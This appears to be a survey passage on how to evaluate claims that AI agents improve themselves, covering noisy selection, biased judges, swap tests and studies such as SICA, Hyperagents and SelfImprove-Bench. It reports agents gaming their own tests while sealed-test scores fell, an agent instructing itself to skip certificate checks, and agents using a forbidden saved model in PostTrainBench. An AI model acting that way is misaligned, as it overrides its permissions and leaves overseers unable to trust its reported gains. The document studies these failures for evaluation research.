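Pu and colleagues divide self-improvement into four stages. The system diagnoses a weakness, proposes a change, evaluates the proposal, and adopts it if it passes. A coding agent might notice that it often submits untested code, draft an instruction to run tests first, try it on other tasks, and add it permanently to its prompt. The agent could also change a tool, its own code or its model's weights. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

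Each round of self-improvement builds on the changes adopted in the previous one. If the evaluation wrongly approves a change, the next version works with it, learns from experience shaped by it, and may rely on it when judging later proposals. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. In response, a self-improving agent wrote itself a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction presumably helped on the original tasks, so the score gave no reason to reject it.

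A loop can also seem to make progress when it never finds an improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how often this happens. Suppose a system tests 99 proposals that are all exactly as good as the original, and adopts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors are independent, the i-th score in the sequence has a 1/i chance of being the highest yet. The expected number of adopted changes is therefore

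1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

If a system tests 100 equally good variants of itself one at a time, with independent random errors in their scores, and keeps each variant that beats the best score so far, it will record about four successive "improvements" on average, each apparently building on the last. The average total apparent gain is the same as from testing all 100 together and keeping the best. In real loops the errors are usually correlated, because every version takes the same tests, so the numbers will differ. Developers can measure the effect directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback and seeing how much apparent progress it makes.

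### When the system marks its own work

Running enough fresh tests averages out luck, but not a judge's bias. In work by Song and colleagues, for example, a model's code reviews became more favourable as the code got worse. In another study that Pu and colleagues cite, one model wrote tasks and another solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. A system that treats such agreement as a sign of correctness will train itself to repeat the mistake with more confidence.

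Tests that an agent writes for itself have a similar weakness. Pu and colleagues cite a study by Guo and colleagues in which agents could rewrite their behaviour and their tests. The agents could keep scoring well on their own tests while their performance on sealed tests declined. Requiring changes to pass an outside test reduced this decline.

An outside test helps less if its grader makes the same mistakes as the system's own judge. Chen and colleagues express this as

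measured gain − true gain = λ × (increase in the judge's bias),

where λ is the share of the bias that the outside grader has in common with the system's judge. Suppose an agent learns to write more confidently, and its own judge comes to overrate it by 10 points more than before. An outside grader with λ = 0.6 will report a gain of 6 points even if the agent's work is no better.

Using a model from another company as the judge doesn't guarantee a low λ. In a study by Zhou that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy, checked against a hidden key, stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted some of the same wrong answers. To measure how much bias two graders share, evaluators need a reference whose errors are unrelated to theirs, such as a program that checks the result or a panel of experts whose agreement has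 been measured.

Agents can also exploit a benchmark when their task is to improve another model. PostTrainBench gives agents a limited amount of computation to train a model further. Pu and colleagues report that its developers observed contamination and saw agents substitute a saved model they had no permission to use. A high score obtained in these ways doesn't show that the agent is good at training models. In audits of research agents, auditors missed some exploits even when they had the full record of the agent's actions and reran the result on held-out tests.

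### Three claims about self-improvement

To the claims of genuine and sustained improvement, Pu and colleagues add a third, that the system has become better at improving itself. Each requires a different comparison:

| Claim | Comparison that tests it | Result that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The update helped | Old and new versions on tasks that nobody used to choose the update, with an independent grader | A higher score on the tasks that guided the choice |
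| The gain lasted | The same test on each later version, with a check that it still uses the change | A high score just after adoption |
| The system became better at improving | Old and new improvement procedures, each applied to the same starting system with the same budget | A better final system, or a long series of gains |

The third claim is the one that matters for predictions of accelerating progress. In *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), Liu, Feng and colleagues use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They point out that a fixed improver can produce better and better agents without improving itself. An agent that adds "run the tests first" to its prompt changes how it works. It would also change its improver if it replaced its method of proposing such instructions, for example by comparing several candidates instead of trying only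 one.

To be compared fairly, two improvers need to start from the same system, not just from systems with the same score. Suppose that systems A and B both score zero, but A is hard to improve and B is easy, so any improver will raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one will look eight times as good, although the two are equally effective. A better improver may also produce smaller gains because the system it works on is already close to a perfect score.

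In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system completely determines its improver, no number of ordinary runs can separate their effects. They instead propose a swap test, which applies an earlier and a later improver to identical copies of one system and compares the results. A simpler experiment lets the improver change in one run and keeps it fixed in another. This shows whether letting the improver change improves results over a whole run, but it doesn't directly compare the two improvers because the runs soon produce different systems.

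Few researchers have done the swap test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used for selection, and 22% repeated the whole loop and tested the results at least twice. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 gave an old and a new improver the same starting point and budget.

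A language model did most of the coding for this survey and often made mistakes in a sample that people checked. The human-checked figures were lower, at 45% for unused tasks and 14% for repeated runs. The count of 4 out of 26 is more reliable because someone independently coded all the improver comparisons. The count shows how rarely researchers have tested the claim, not that it is usually false.

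### SICA and Hyperagents

SICA, a coding agent from 2025, edits its own code, prompts and tools, and the revised versions make later edits. Pu and colleagues report that its success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench rose from 17% to a peak of 53% across 15 self-edits, at a cost of about $7,000. Picking the best version exaggerates the gain, but probably not by much. If all 16 versions had a true success rate of 17%, the best score would average only about 26% by luck.

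The result is therefore good evidence that the later agent did better on these tasks. It doesn't show that SICA became better at improving itself, because the researchers never ran the loop with a fixed improver. The original agent might have found equally good changes if it had written all 15 edits.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did include that comparison. Its system combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself, while the underlying language model stays fixed. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. Another was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking, and were finally tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The researchers ran each version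 of the system five times for 100 rounds.

On paper review, both versions started at 0.0, and the median test score reached 0.710 with an editable meta agent but was still 0.0 with a fixed one. On robotics, both started at 0.060, and the median reached 0.372 with the editable meta agent and 0.213 with the fixed one.

The paper-review result looks more impressive than it is. Random guessing would get about half of the accept-or-reject decisions right, so lack of knowledge about papers can't explain the score of zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that the original agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Part of the gain came from fixing that, which the system with a fixed meta agent usually failed to do. When people adapted an older system's fixed improvement procedure to these tasks by hand, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, which was not statistically significantly different from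 the editable system.

A second experiment came closer to a swap test. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them learn a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and tried every combination of original and evolved parts:

| Task agent at the start | Meta agent | Median gain in test score |
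|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.100 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.620 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 |

The first and third rows start from the same task agent and allow the same number of rounds, so the difference in their results comes from the meta agent. This is good evidence that the system became better at improving agents, at least under these conditions. The evolved meta agents had learned, among other things, to keep records of earlier scores and notes on what had worked.

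The original task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so it is unclear how much of the 0.620 came from better grading. A separate run started with a strong human-designed grading program and, over 200 rounds, raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The gain was useful but much smaller, and there was no matching run with the original meta agent. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. To show acceleration, they would need repeated swap tests in which each new improver beat the last by a growing margin.

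Pu and colleagues describe one other well-controlled comparison, between trained and untrained improvers in a system called Evo². Both used the same starting scaffolds, search method and model for doing the tasks. However, the cost figures leave out training, which the benefits of later use have to make up for.

### Learning from experience

Self-improving agents often save what they learn as notes, strategies or small programs, which researchers call artifacts. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such artifacts help in new games. Each model played a set of training games, studied the results and revised its artifacts. Its weights stayed fixed, and it began every game with no memory except what it had saved. The researchers then tested it in games it could not study, some of them against stronger opponents.

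On the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5's score in games it had not studied rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, averaged over the last five of 20 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from almost zero to 36.9%, and several other models hardly improved. Each round had only 12 such games, so a single round's score could easily be off by 10 points or more. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. But on a small Go board, Fable 5's score rose from 0% to 50% against stronger opponents, compared with 20% to 80% against ordinary ones.

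Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the gain in score per dollar spent on learning. Across the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Fable 5 gained 57, though Fable 5 reached the highest level. These figures depend on what companies charge for their models, and the ranking also depends on the game. In NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000.

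The experiment also shows why developers should test every version. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until the last round, when it made an error while writing a tool and its performance dropped sharply. Agents that learned little often ignored relevant artifacts. Those that learned more tended to use them but sometimes still made the mistake that the artifact addressed. Because the procedure for revising artifacts never changed, the study provides evidence about whether gains occur and last, but not about whether a model gets better at improving itself.

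### From replay to transfer

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measured how far gains spread. They let three kinds of self-improving agent practise on six games and then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. One agent revised its notes, another revised its whole scaffold, and the third was a version of Hyperagents. A count of their published results gives:

| Test | Improved | Unchanged | Got worse |
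|---|---|---|---|
| Replays of earlier practice tasks | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| New tasks in the same game, same difficulty | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| A different game that needs the same main ability | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Gains usually extended to new tasks in the same game, so simple memorisation can't explain them. They carried over to another game only slightly more than half the time. Transfer also depended on the direction. Practice on a game called Hero helped all three agents with one called Sweepmine, but practice on Sweepmine made all three worse at Hero. For games that needed a different main ability, Xu and colleagues report results only for the Hyperagents version, which improved in five of eight cases.

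Agents did worse on replays than on new tasks, but the two tests differ in more than familiarity. A replay compares versions from partway through practice on a single task, while the other tests compare the first and last versions on a group of tasks. The replays still show that an agent can lose the ability to do something it has practised even as its average on new tasks goes up.

The counts also hide the size of the changes. Xu and colleagues report each gain as a share of the possible improvement:

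(new score − old score) / (reference score − old score).

This makes small changes look large when the old score is close to the reference score. One agent's score on new tasks in a farming game fell only from 1.105 to 1.080, but the formula gives a loss of 33.8%.

### Saved artifacts that never become a capability

Researchers often argue that a self-improving agent works because it saves artifacts, behaves differently when it uses them, and gets higher scores. A November 2026 study, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, found all three signs in systems that had not gained the ability they seemed to have. It used Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. A program could therefore determine which moves were good in each position. Three well-known methods of self-improvement, all using the same model, each failed at a different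 point:

- Reflexion saves written lessons from past games. In 1,756 test positions, its share of good moves rose from 8.0% to as much as 10.3%. But this happened only because it made fewer illegal moves. Among its legal moves, the share of good ones did not rise in any of 12 comparisons.
- Voyager writes small programs that look for useful moves, and a script decides which program to follow. It learned to build four in a row with both ends open, yet missed all 20 chances to win in one move. The programs were sound, but the script chose to block the opponent before it looked for a win. (The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are not 20 independent failures.)
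- The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own strategy code. An early version gained 522 of the test positions, lost 139, and took all 19 of its chances to win. Later versions lost good moves without gaining any, or barely changed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the most instructive case because its early gain was real. Its share of good moves was 48.7% at the start and 63.0% in the last version, a gain of 14 points. But the early version's gains and losses imply that it had already reached about 70%, so the system then lost about a third of its progress. Yet the score that guided its evolution was more than twice as high for the last version as for the first revised one.

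These results show that the three usual signs are not enough, and that a developer should compare versions position by position and test the complete system as well as its parts. The results come from one game and one model, so they don't show how common such failures are.

### Would automated AI research improve only what it can measure?

Some people expect that once AI systems can do AI research, each generation will quickly build a better one, until models surpass people at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research would not lead there quickly, because a system shut inside a data centre could improve only at what it can practise and measure. The argument has four steps:

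1. AI models become good at tasks they have practised, and there is little sign of a general ability that spreads to everything else.
2. For most work, AI companies have text about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no relevant examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because the system can't check them against reality. For some tasks, the missing information is how customers or voters will respond, and it doesn't exist until someone acts.

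An isolated system would then keep raising its benchmark scores without getting better at most real work. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but would have to wait for companies to deploy models throughout the economy and learn from the results.

One piece of Reed's evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. Reed cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, and infers that developers can raise the score without producing more acceptable code. But METR had only weak evidence that the score overstated the rate of improvement.

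The first step can also be challenged, because training on some tasks may help with others more than Reed expects. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects range from architecture to animation, has risen sixteenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is mostly confined to coding. However, outsiders don't know how much the developers trained their models on similar work. Reed can also point to Epoch AI's finding in November that none of six leading models met its standard for an employee, and to the uneven transfer between games in SelfImprove-Bench.

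Reed's fourth step is most convincing for work whose success depends on other people's choices, and less convincing for engineering and mathematics. Physicists know the laws that govern a walking robot well enough to build useful simulators, and the Hyperagents experiment used one. Nobody has an equally good simulator of what customers will want from a new product.

The most serious reply is that an AI system doesn't need to master every task in advance if it can learn new ones quickly. Reed answers that researchers can't develop a good general learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The evidence so far is mixed. The evolved meta agents in Hyperagents had never worked on mathematics grading, yet they improved a grading agent much faster than the original meta agents did, which suggests that a method of learning can transfer to a new kind of task. But they still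 needed expert-graded solutions, the kind of outside feedback Reed considers indispensable. In the Agent Plasticity experiments, the model that learned most efficiently from board games got worse at NetHack, so a system that learns quickly in one setting may not do so in another.

Reed's data centre is also more isolated than a real AI company. Reed accepts that these companies can learn from their own use of AI for coding, and that they might build factories or run other businesses to collect data. If they did, the dispute would be mainly about speed, since factories and customers give feedback much more slowly than automatic tests. Researchers could test the argument on a smaller scale by letting an automated system improve a model using only a laboratory's benchmarks. They could then give the old and new models real projects from fields for which the system had no data. If the gains on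 those projects were as large as the benchmark gains, that would count against Reed's argument.
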